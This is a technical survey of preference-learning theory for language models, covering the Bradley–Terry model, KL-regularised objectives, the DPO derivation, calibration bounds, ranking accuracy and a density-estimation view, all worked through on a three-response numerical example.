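# The theory of preference learning for generative models: what comparisons identify, how losses are designed, and what training converges to

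## The data, the Bradley–Terry model and the training objectives

Preference learning trains a generative model, such as a language model or an image model, on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict a very large body of writing. The model can then continue almost any text plausibly, including much that nobody would want as an answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A language model should be able to recognise the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

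One remedy is to collect good answers and train the model to imitate them. Comparisons are often easier to collect, since choosing between two summaries takes less skill than writing one. They also seem easier for people to give than numerical scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. They applied to language models an approach from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short film clips of an artificial agent's behaviour, recorded their choices, and fitted a reward to them.

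### Where the comparisons come from

A record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response was preferred. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

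Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe the process behind such records as a sampling distribution with four parts:

- a distribution over prompts x;
- a source of one response, which draws it at random given the prompt;
- a source of the other response, which may be the same model or a different one;
- a judge, who picks one of the two responses with some probability that depends on the prompt and on both responses.

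The designer of the dataset chooses the prompts and both sources of responses, but cannot set the judge's probabilities, which come from the environment where the verdicts are collected. In many open datasets, one model supplies both responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly assumes that the two responses are independent draws from a common distribution. None of these four parts is the distribution that the finished model should have. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training uses samples from that target distribution, but here, as Zhang and Ranganath point out, the developer has only samples from the competing sources and the verdicts between them.

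Ziegler and colleagues gave their contractors written guidelines and about 100 worked comparisons. The contractors chose the best of four responses, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement. Even with this guidance, the contractors agreed with the researchers on 38% of the sentiment questions and 46% of the summarisation questions, and the researchers agreed with one another on only about 60%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two later projects. Because judges disagree this often, a verdict is treated as a random event with a probability.

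The central quantity in the theory is the preference probability η(x, y, y'), the probability that the judge picks response y over response y' for a prompt x. Swapping the responses gives η(x, y', y) = 1 − η(x, y, y') if the judge must choose and the order of presentation has no effect. With enough comparisons of y and y' for the prompt x, η is easy to estimate as the share that y wins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, distinguish η from the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair of responses is shown to the judge. The designer controls this distribution by choosing the prompts and the sources of responses. For instance, Ziegler and colleagues tried gathering new comparisons from the model as it improved, which changed the pairs the judges saw but not η for any given pair.

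### The Bradley–Terry model

A language model can produce far more responses than anyone can compare, so the developer needs some assumption that links one comparison to another. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a number, the reward r(x, y), and makes the preference probability depend only on the difference between two rewards:

η(x, y, y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

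The logistic function σ maps a reward difference of zero to a probability of one half and a large positive difference to a probability near one. Equivalently, η = e^r / (e^r + e^r'), where r and r' are the rewards of y and y'. The log-odds of the preference, log(η / (1 − η)), therefore equal the reward difference r(x, y) − r(x, y').

According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Zermelo set out the Bradley–Terry model for chess in 1928, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and some of the literature also names it after Luce because of his 1959 work on choice. Chess players still use a close relative, the Elo rating. Christiano and colleagues explain their reward by comparing it to Elo, since a gap in reward predicts which option wins a comparison much as a gap in Elo points predicts who wins a game.

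Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by supposing that the judge perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Normally distributed errors lead instead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. The precise shape of the error distribution is therefore probably not the assumption to worry about.

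The other derivation shows a stronger assumption. It begins from a rule that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1955: the odds of y over y'' must equal the odds of y over y' multiplied by the odds of y' over y''. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, a judge prefers one response to a second with probability 0.6, and the second to a third with probability 0.7. The odds are 1.5 and about 2.33, and their product is 3.5, so the judge must prefer the first response to the third with probability 0.778. Real judges can break this rule, and when they do, no reward reproduces their preferences exactly.

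From here on, the numerical examples use a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, ln 2 and ln 4 (about 0, 0.693 and 1.386). B's reward exceeds A's by ln 2, so B beats A with odds of 2 to 1, or probability 2/3. C also beats B with probability 2/3, because their rewards differ by the same amount. C's reward exceeds A's by ln 4, so C beats A with odds of 4 to 1, or probability 4/5. These odds satisfy Good's rule, since 2 × 2 = 4.

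### Fitting a reward with the logistic loss

The developer sees verdicts and has to work back to rewards. The standard method is maximum likelihood: choose the reward under which the recorded verdicts are most probable. Write y⁺ for the winner of a comparison and y⁻ for the loser. The Bradley–Terry probability of the verdict is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), and its negative logarithm is the logistic loss:

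loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. Wills and colleagues write the loss as log(1 + e^(−a f)), a form familiar from binary classification. Here f is the predicted difference, and the label a is +1 if y wins and −1 if y' wins.

The average loss is lowest when the fitted win probability equals the true one, as the comparison of B with A shows. B wins two times in three, so the correct reward difference is ln 2. If the fitted rewards are equal, the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, whoever wins. With the correct difference, the loss is 0.405 when B wins and 1.099 when A wins, for an average of 0.637. If the fitted difference is too large and implies that B wins 90% of the time, the loss is 0.105 when B wins and 2.303 when A wins. The average is then 0.838, which is higher than with equal rewards.

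In practice a neural network computes the reward. This network is often a copy of the language model with an added final linear layer that returns a single number. The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The derivation of DPO below uses this fact.

### The KL-regularised objective

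In the example, training the model only to maximize the reward would produce a model that answers C every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that errors in the reward do not cause it. C is the best response, but a language model that always gives the same response has lost its variety and no longer gives any indication of its uncertainty.

The usual remedy is a penalty for straying from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π₀(y | x) the probability under the reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The KL-regularised objective is to maximise

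E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π produces, and β > 0 sets the price of departure. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the model, and it holds the model near the kind of text on which the fitted reward is reliable. In their style tasks it was also part of the task itself, because the judges rated style and the penalty had to maintain coherence and relevance.

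If π can be any probability distribution, the objective has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues give a short proof in an appendix. We fix a prompt and omit it from the notation.

1. Write both terms as one average under π. The objective is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).
2. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum. The task is now to minimise the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − r(y)/β.
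3. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), move it inside the fraction. This gives the average of log(π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)]).
4. The expression in square brackets does not sum to one over the responses. Call its sum Z, and define π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which does.
5. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π‖π*) − log Z. The choice of π has no effect on Z, and by Gibbs' inequality the divergence is at least zero, with equality only at π = π*.

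So the best model multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

In the example, suppose the reference model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1 the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2 and 4. Their products with the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to Z = 1.9. At β = 0.5 the factors are 1, 4 and 16, the products are 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2, and Z is 4.9.

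| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.102 |
| B | ln 2 | 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| C | ln 4 | 0.2 | 0.421 | 0.653 |

Halving β moves a lot of probability to C, although the preferences are the same in both columns. Collapse no longer maximizes the objective. At β = 1, a model that always answers C gets the highest reward, 1.386, but its divergence from the reference model is ln 5, or 1.609, so its objective value is −0.223. The unchanged reference model scores 0.485, and the target scores 0.642.

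A real language model has too many possible responses to tabulate π* this way, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, the fitted reward scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model's parameters to increase the score minus the penalty. Fitting the reward and then using it to train the model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

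### From the objective to direct preference optimisation

RLHF is laborious because it needs several networks and constant sampling from the model during training. Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by rearranging the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy.

Start with the solution and take logarithms:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

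Solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

This looks like no help, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give and is expensive even to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same number in both. Subtract, and it cancels:

r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − β log(π*(y' | x) / π₀(y' | x)).

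Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for a given response. The last step is to put the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and to put the resulting difference into the logistic loss:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))).

The implicit reward, β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), replaces the reward used earlier. At the β = 1 target, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z = ln 1.9, so the gaps between neighbours are still ln 2. The model therefore predicts the right preference probabilities, 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, and nobody has to compute Z.

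In a gradient step on the loss, each record pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with weight β σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner). The weight is large when the loser has the higher implicit reward and small when the winner does. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every record has weight β/2. At the β = 1 target, the pushes balance. B beats A in two thirds of that pair's records, each with weight 1/3, and A beats B in the other third, each with weight 2/3. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

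In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than RLHF with PPO, and it matched or improved response quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The algebra behind DPO does not guarantee these results. It requires that a Bradley–Terry reward exists and that the model can represent π*, and whether DPO and RLHF arrive at the same model depends on such conditions.

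We know the rewards in the three-response example, but a developer has only comparison results, a loss function and a training run. This raises three questions. First, what could the developer learn about the reward, or about a model's quality, from unlimited comparisons? Second, which model does a given loss recover, especially when its assumptions fail? Third, does training reach that model with the comparisons and computing time the developer has?

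## Preference learning as classification

Fitting preferences can be treated as two-class classification, where the input is a prompt with two responses and the label records which response won. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reduces the Bradley–Terry fit to training a two-class classifier with cross-entropy, also called the logistic loss. The only special requirement is that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the predicted reward difference.

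Sun and colleagues also explain why learning from preference data requires a classifier that can handle new inputs. Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, had collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, enough to give each model its own rating, as a chess player has. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate N separate ratings, which takes on the order of N log N comparisons. The reward must therefore be a function of the response's text, so that it can be computed for new responses.

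Ideally, a classifier would make as few errors as possible, but the number of errors jumps as the parameters change, so minimising it directly is usually intractable. Practitioners instead minimise a smoother surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, and statisticians have worked out when a low surrogate loss guarantees few errors. Wills and colleagues apply these results to DPO.

### The best predictor and its decisions

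Let f(x, y, y') be any function that returns a number for a prompt and two responses, where a positive number predicts that y wins. For the moment, f need not be a difference between two rewards. Fix one prompt and pair, with preference probability η, and write u for the value of f. The expected logistic loss is

η log(1 + e^(−u)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^u).

Its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − η. This is zero when σ(u) = η, or equivalently when u = log(η / (1 − η)), and the derivative increases with u, so there is only one minimum. The best unrestricted predictor is therefore the log-odds of the preference. (If the judge always picks y, the loss keeps falling as u grows and the minimum lies at infinity.)

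The sign of f decides which verdict it predicts. A positive f agrees with the judge with probability η, and a negative f with probability 1 − η. The best decision is to side with the more probable verdict, and its accuracy is the larger of η and 1 − η. The log-odds, which minimise the expected logistic loss, are positive exactly when η exceeds one half, so minimising that loss also gives the most accurate decisions. Statisticians call this property Fisher consistency. In the three-response example, the judge's verdicts vary, so if judges see the three pairs equally often, no predictor can be more accurate than the average of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, or 0.711.

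The log-odds also measure the strength of each preference, which does not affect the decision. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward needs only to put responses in the right order, so an ordinary binary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry model. The right order is enough for picking the best response from a list, but the solution to the KL-regularised objective also depends on the size of the reward differences. Doubling every reward preserves the order but has the same effect as halving β, which made C much more likely in the example.

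### From excess risk to lost accuracy

Training rarely reaches the exact minimum, so Fisher consistency alone is of limited use. Let L(f) be the expected logistic loss of a predictor and L* the lowest value any predictor could reach. Their difference is the excess risk. Let P(f) be the accuracy of the predictor's decisions, with half credit for ties, and P* the best possible accuracy. Wills and colleagues prove the calibration inequality

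P* − P(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L*).

The proof has four steps.

1. For one prompt and pair, let q = σ(f) be the predicted probability that y wins. The excess loss is η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, that is, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities η and q.
2. If η and q are on the same side of one half, the decision is right and loses no accuracy. If they are on opposite sides, the decision loses |2η − 1|, which is twice the distance from η to one half. Since q is on the far side of one half, this is at most 2|η − q|. A tie loses half as much, so the same limit holds.
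3. Pinsker's inequality bounds a difference in probability by a divergence. Here it gives |η − q| ≤ √(KL/2), so the lost accuracy is at most √2 · √KL.
4. Average over prompts and pairs. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average divergence is the excess risk.

An excess risk of 0.005 thus limits the lost accuracy to √0.01, or 0.10. Halving that limit takes a quarter of the excess risk.

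For a single pair, the inequality can be nearly exact. Suppose a predictor's probability for the comparison of B with A is just on the wrong side of one half. It loses 1/3 in accuracy. Its expected loss is about 0.693 against a minimum of 0.637, which gives an upper bound of 0.336 on the loss in accuracy. Averaged over all three pairs, the inequality is much looser. One wrong decision adds at least 0.019 to the average loss, so a predictor with an excess risk of 0.005 must decide every pair correctly. The general limit is still 0.10 because it also covers preferences that are close to evenly split, where wrong decisions add very little to the loss.

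This part of the theory is standard, as Wills and colleagues acknowledge. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) already gives the log-odds as the minimiser of the logistic loss, and its general theorem yields the same factor of √2 with the constants for that loss. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows that such a guarantee holds exactly when a prediction with the wrong sign always has a higher expected loss than the best prediction. It also gives the tightest possible bound for any loss. For the logistic loss at an excess risk of 0.005, that bound is 0.0999, so the simpler formula is almost as tight. Wills and colleagues' own contribution at this stage is to apply the theory to DPO and interpret the resulting accuracy as a property of the trained model.

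To use the inequality, a developer has to know L*, which depends on how much the judges disagree. In the example, L* is 0.591, so a loss of 0.596 is very good, but the developer could not tell this from the training log alone.

L* is the minimum over all predictors, so a particular neural network may be unable to reach it. DPO adds another restriction because its predictions are differences between implicit rewards, and some preferences don't fit any reward. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that the guarantee can become vacuous if we measure excess risk against the best model in the available class instead of L*.

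Their counterexample uses a single pair. Suppose the judge always prefers y' to y, but the two responses are so similar that every network in the class gives them almost the same score. A network that scores all responses equally has a loss of ln 2 on this pair, and the best network in the class has a loss only slightly lower, by a gap that can be arbitrarily small. But the best network ranks the pair correctly, while the other gives a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as an error. The argument also works if the other network scores y slightly higher than y'. In practice, the pair might be two solutions to a sum that differ in one digit.

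This does not contradict the calibration inequality. The preference is certain, so L* is zero, the excess risk is about 0.693, and the inequality's upper bound is above 1. Mohri and Zhong warn in their abstract that the ranking error can stay high when the surrogate loss goes to zero, but in their proof only the gap between the loss and the best network's loss goes to zero, while the loss itself stays near ln 2. They also prove that the correct ranking does follow if there are finitely many comparisons with fixed, non-contradictory verdicts, and if the network can rank them all correctly and scale up its scores without limit. Verdicts are not fixed when judges disagree as often as Ziegler and colleagues' contractors did.

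### Contextual preference accuracy

For a model trained with DPO, f is the difference between two implicit rewards. It is positive exactly when

π(y | x) / π(y' | x) > π₀(y | x) / π₀(y' | x).

So a decision in favour of y means that training raised y relative to y', compared with the reference model. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as how often the model has raised the preferred response relative to the other one, with half credit where the ratio has not changed. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025), which studies mislabelled comparisons, uses the same sign to define error but counts an unchanged ratio as a full error. Before training, every ratio is unchanged, so the accuracy is 1/2 by the first definition and the error rate is 100% by the second.

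Contextual preference accuracy depends on a change in a ratio, so it does not determine which response the model is more likely to give. The three-response example shows this at β = 2, a heavier penalty than in the earlier table. The factors exp(r/β) are 1, √2 and 2 for A, B and C, which give a target of about (0.378, 0.320, 0.302), so A is the most likely response even though its factor is the smallest.

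| Pair | Probability that the first wins | Ratio of probabilities in the reference model | Ratio at β = 2 | Ratio at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 2/3 | 0.600 | 0.849 | 1.200 |
| C against B | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.943 | 1.333 |
| C against A | 4/5 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.600 |

At β = 2, all three ratios have risen in favour of the better response. The model decides every pair correctly, its contextual preference accuracy reaches the maximum of 0.711, and its excess risk is zero. But it still gives A, the worst response, most often. This is consistent with successful training, because the reference model strongly favoured A and the objective at β = 2 heavily penalises moving away from the reference model.

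### Ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. This is closer to what many people would expect preference training to achieve. The reference model affects ranking accuracy only through its effect on training. The target model in the example has a ranking accuracy of 100% at β = 1 and zero at β = 2, where it gets all three pairs wrong.

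Chen and colleagues write the ideal model's ratio of winner to loser as the reference model's ratio multiplied by (η / (1 − η))^(1/β), where η is the probability that the judge prefers the winner. For C against A, this ratio exceeds 1 only when β is below about 1.51. At β = 2, a model can rank C above A only if its implied probability that C beats A is at least 86%, which overestimates the true figure of 80%.

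They then tested openly available models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT, on up to 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. Most had a ranking accuracy below 60%. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four models scored between 40% and 42%. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities, but correcting for length raised the scores only to 53% or 54%. Chen and colleagues also calculated from their formula that perfect training with a middling value of β would have scored 93% to 99% without the length correction and 73% to 98% with it.

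The reference model's effect on the ideal solution therefore explained only a small part of the low scores, although it explains everything in the β = 2 example. The ideal figures are probably somewhat too high, though, because the calculation treats a preference as almost certain where all the raters of a pair agreed, and a few more raters might have shown it to be weaker.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using three random seeds for each model. In the Pythia run they report in most detail, the loss fell steadily, mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were wrong at the start. These models are small and old, and all the runs used one dataset, so the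 percentages may not hold for current models or other data. The distinction between changing a ratio and reversing a ranking still applies to models of any size.

### Where the analogy ends

A classifier such as a spam filter has no influence on which emails arrive, so its accuracy on a representative sample is a good guide to its usefulness. A language model, however, produces the responses its users read, and these may be quite unlike those in the comparison data.

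Suppose the example has a fourth response, D, which is gibberish. The reference model gives it a probability of 0.01, and no judge ever sees it. Suppose also that training produces a model that gives D a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among A, B and C in the proportions of the β = 1 target. The DPO loss on comparisons among A, B and C depends only on the ratios between their probabilities, so at β = 1 it is as low as it can be. Contextual preference accuracy and ranking accuracy are at their maximum too. Real training need not go this far, but Chen and colleagues cite several reports of DPO lowering the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses, which means other responses must gain probability.

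They also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the probability that a judge prefers a model's response to a competitor's. GPT-4 judged 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at different points in DPO training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on, but as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability the model acquired before preference training, although they did not test this directly. Ordinary overfitting does not seem to be the cause, because the loss on held-out comparisons was still falling when the win rate began to drop.

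## Preference learning as density estimation

Ordinary density estimation learns a distribution from its samples. A preference dataset contains comparisons between responses from other sources, not samples from the distribution the developer wants. These comparisons can still determine a density, but only with an assumption about how the judge's verdicts depend on it.

### Luce's choice rule

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that the judge has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses. For a fixed prompt, the judge follows Luce's choice rule, which comes from mathematical psychology:

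η(y, y') = p*(y) / (p*(y) + p*(y')).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = log p*. The rule therefore puts no new restriction on the verdicts, but under it the reward represents the logarithm of a probability.

Under this assumption, fitting a reward amounts to estimating p*. If every pair has some chance of being shown to the judge, the logistic loss is lowest when the fitted preference probabilities match the true ones on every pair. The differences r(y) − r(y') must then equal log p*(y) − log p*(y'), so exp(r) is proportional to p*. In the three-response example, exp(r) is 1, 2 and 4 for A, B and C, and dividing by the sum gives p* = (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). The reference model's probabilities affect how often the judge sees each pair, but not which density best fits the judge's choices.

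Dumoulin and colleagues tested the result in one dimension, using a density with a narrow peak at −2.5 and a wider one at 2.5. They drew 32,768 pairs of points uniformly between −10 and 10, simulated a judge who followed Luce's rule, and fitted a small neural network as the reward r. The normalised exp(r) closely matched the judge's density.

The model can be trained without a separate reward by using its own log-probability, log π(y), as the reward in the logistic loss. The loss is then lowest at π = p*. The logistic loss determines a reward only up to an additive constant, but here the constant is fixed because the model's probabilities must sum to one. This method is DPO with β = 1 and no reference model.

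### The same verdicts under different assumptions

Judges might not follow Luce's rule, so Dumoulin and colleagues extend the result to a family of rules. The judge prefers y to y' with probability σ(Ω(y) − Ω(y')), where

Ω(y) = f(y) log p*(y) + g(y), with f(y) > 0.

Luce's rule has f = 1 and g = 0. The DPO loss applies the same kind of rule to the model π, with f = β and g = −β log π₀. If the judge and the model share the same f and g, the loss is lowest when π = p*. When the model matches every verdict of the judge, their values of Ω differ only by a constant c, so p*(y) = π(y) exp(c/f(y)). If c were positive, p* would exceed π for every response, which is impossible because both sum to one. A negative c is impossible for the same reason, so c must be zero.

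In the example, DPO training at β = 1 ends at (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). If the judge ignores how fluent or common a response is to begin with and rewards only improvement relative to the reference model, then the judge shares DPO's f and g, and the trained model is exactly the judge's preference distribution. If the judge instead follows Luce's rule, the judge's distribution is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), but DPO produces π₀(y) p*(y)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one. Both judges prefer B to A with probability 2/3 and C to A with probability 4/5, so the developer can't tell from any number of comparisons which judge made them.

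For text, Luce's rule tends to favor short sentences, because a long sentence has a lower probability partly because there are so many more long sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a small language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used its probabilities to simulate a judge. Under Luce's rule, the judge preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 in 97% of comparisons, even though the model had learned to write only long ones. When they raised each probability to the power of one over the sentence's length, the figure fell to 5%. This length-adjusted rule belongs to the same family, with f equal to one over the length, so the recovery result still applies if the model uses the same rule.

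### What a wrong assumption does

Dumoulin and colleagues also simulate pooling verdicts from judges with opposite tastes and treating them as one judge's. In their example, one person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. The experimenter picks one of them at random, serves two coffees at random temperatures, and records the choice but not who made it. A model fitted to these records put much of its probability between the two favourite temperatures, on lukewarm coffee that neither person likes.

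A simplified version with three temperatures shows why. The iced-coffee drinker gives 40% of the verdicts and the hot-coffee drinker gives 60%, and each always chooses the coffee closer to their favourite temperature. Lukewarm coffee then beats iced coffee 60% of the time, because the hot-coffee drinker chooses it, and beats hot coffee 40% of the time, because the iced-coffee drinker does. A single judge who liked both extremes and disliked the middle would almost never choose lukewarm coffee. If the experimenter serves the three pairs equally often, the density from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives lukewarm coffee a probability of about 0.33.

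The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues trained one model on short sentences from a public collection, one on long sentences and one on both. They drew 32,768 pairs of sentences from the third model and used the other two to simulate verdicts. In one dataset, each verdict came from one of two judges chosen at random, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones. In the other dataset, every verdict came from a single judge whose density was an equal mixture of the two. A model trained on the single judge's verdicts wrote mostly short and long sentences, as it should. A model trained on the two judges' verdicts wrote many medium-length sentences, which neither judge favoured.

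The approach separated the two judges in the coffee problem without knowing who gave which verdict, but it failed on the sentences, and it required knowing the number of groups in advance. These are simulations with small models, and real disagreements are rarely this clean. Still, the pooled verdicts in a real dataset might look like random noise, and the developer would have no obvious sign that each judge was quite consistent.

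### Three densities from one set of preferences

Even with a single judge and an exact Bradley–Terry reward, "the preferred distribution" could mean several things. It could be the normalised exp(r) from Luce's rule, or the tilted reference π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, which solves the KL-regularised objective. It could also be the distribution of winning responses in the dataset, which a model would learn if the developer trained it to imitate only those responses.

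To compute the winners' density, suppose that both responses are independent draws from the reference model, and count a comparison of a response with itself as an even chance. Let w(y) be the probability that y beats a random draw from the reference model. For A,

w(A) = 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.39.

The same sum gives 0.55 for B and 0.70 for C. A response can be either the first or the second in the pair, so the winners' density is 2π₀(y)w(y), which is 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28 for A, B and C.

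| Response | Reference model | exp(r), normalised | Winners | Tilted reference, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.390 | 0.263 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.330 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.571 | 0.280 | 0.421 |

A has the most wins because it enters so many comparisons, although it loses to each of the other two responses more often than not. The normalised exp(r) and the tilted reference at β = 1 both rank C first and A last, but they differ in how much more probability they give C. As the earlier comparison of accuracy measures showed, the tilted reference at β = 2 also ranks A first. The densities differ in win rate too, which the next section covers.

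*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) separates how to construct the target distribution from how to approximate it with a model that can generate text. The three densities are different choices of target, and a more accurate training method improves only the approximation.

### Density ratios and noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, estimates a density by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. Suppose the data have density p, the noise has density q, and the two are mixed in equal numbers. By Bayes' rule, an item y is real with probability p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)), so its log-odds of being real are log(p(y)/q(y)). A good classifier learns this log-ratio. The developer chose the noise and knows q, so adding log q(y) to the learned log-ratio gives an estimate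 of log p(y).

In preference data, winners can play the part of data and losers the part of noise. Let p₊ be the density of winners and p₋ the density of losers for a given prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if each record consists of a winner from p₊ and a loser drawn independently from p₋, then a Bradley–Terry reward exists and equals

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

up to a constant for each prompt. The proof takes only a few lines. With independent draws, a record in which y beats y' has probability p₊(y)p₋(y'), and one in which y' beats y has probability p₊(y')p₋(y). The odds of y over y' are the first product divided by the second, which rearranges to [p₊(y)/p₋(y)] / [p₊(y')/p₋(y')]. Taking logarithms gives a difference between two numbers, one for each response, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

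This formula closely resembles DPO's implicit reward. If losers come from the reference model π₀ and winners come from π*, the reference tilted by the reward at β = 1, then the log-ratio is log(π*/π₀). This is DPO's implicit reward, and it equals the true reward minus a constant.

A developer can satisfy the independence condition by drawing winners from a "good" generator and losers from a "bad" one, without a judge comparing the two responses. The learned reward then measures how much more likely a response is under the good generator than under the bad one, so an excellent answer that both write equally often gets a reward of zero. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition fails badly when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, because the two then share most of their words.

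### Testing the ratio on judged pairs

The more common procedure is to draw two responses from one model and ask a judge to label them. In the example, the density of losers, 2π₀(y)(1 − w(y)), is 0.61 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.12 for C. The log-ratios log(p₊/p₋) are −0.447 for A, 0.201 for B and 0.847 for C. The gap between C and A is therefore 1.29, while the true reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39.

This example does not contradict the theorem, because the winner and loser are not independent here. C beats A in 16% of records, but independent draws from the winners and losers would give that pair 17.1% of the time. A beats C in 4% of records, compared with 4.7% under independent draws. The odds of C beating A are therefore 4 to 1 in the records and 3.65 to 1 (log-odds of 1.29) under independent draws.

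Shuffling the dataset has this effect. If the developer keeps all the winners and losers for a prompt but re-pairs them at random, a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 1.29, compared with 1.39 for the original records. The original dataset has an exact Bradley–Terry reward even though it breaks the independence condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Pukdee and colleagues prove a partial converse: whenever a Bradley–Terry reward exists, some other dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities.

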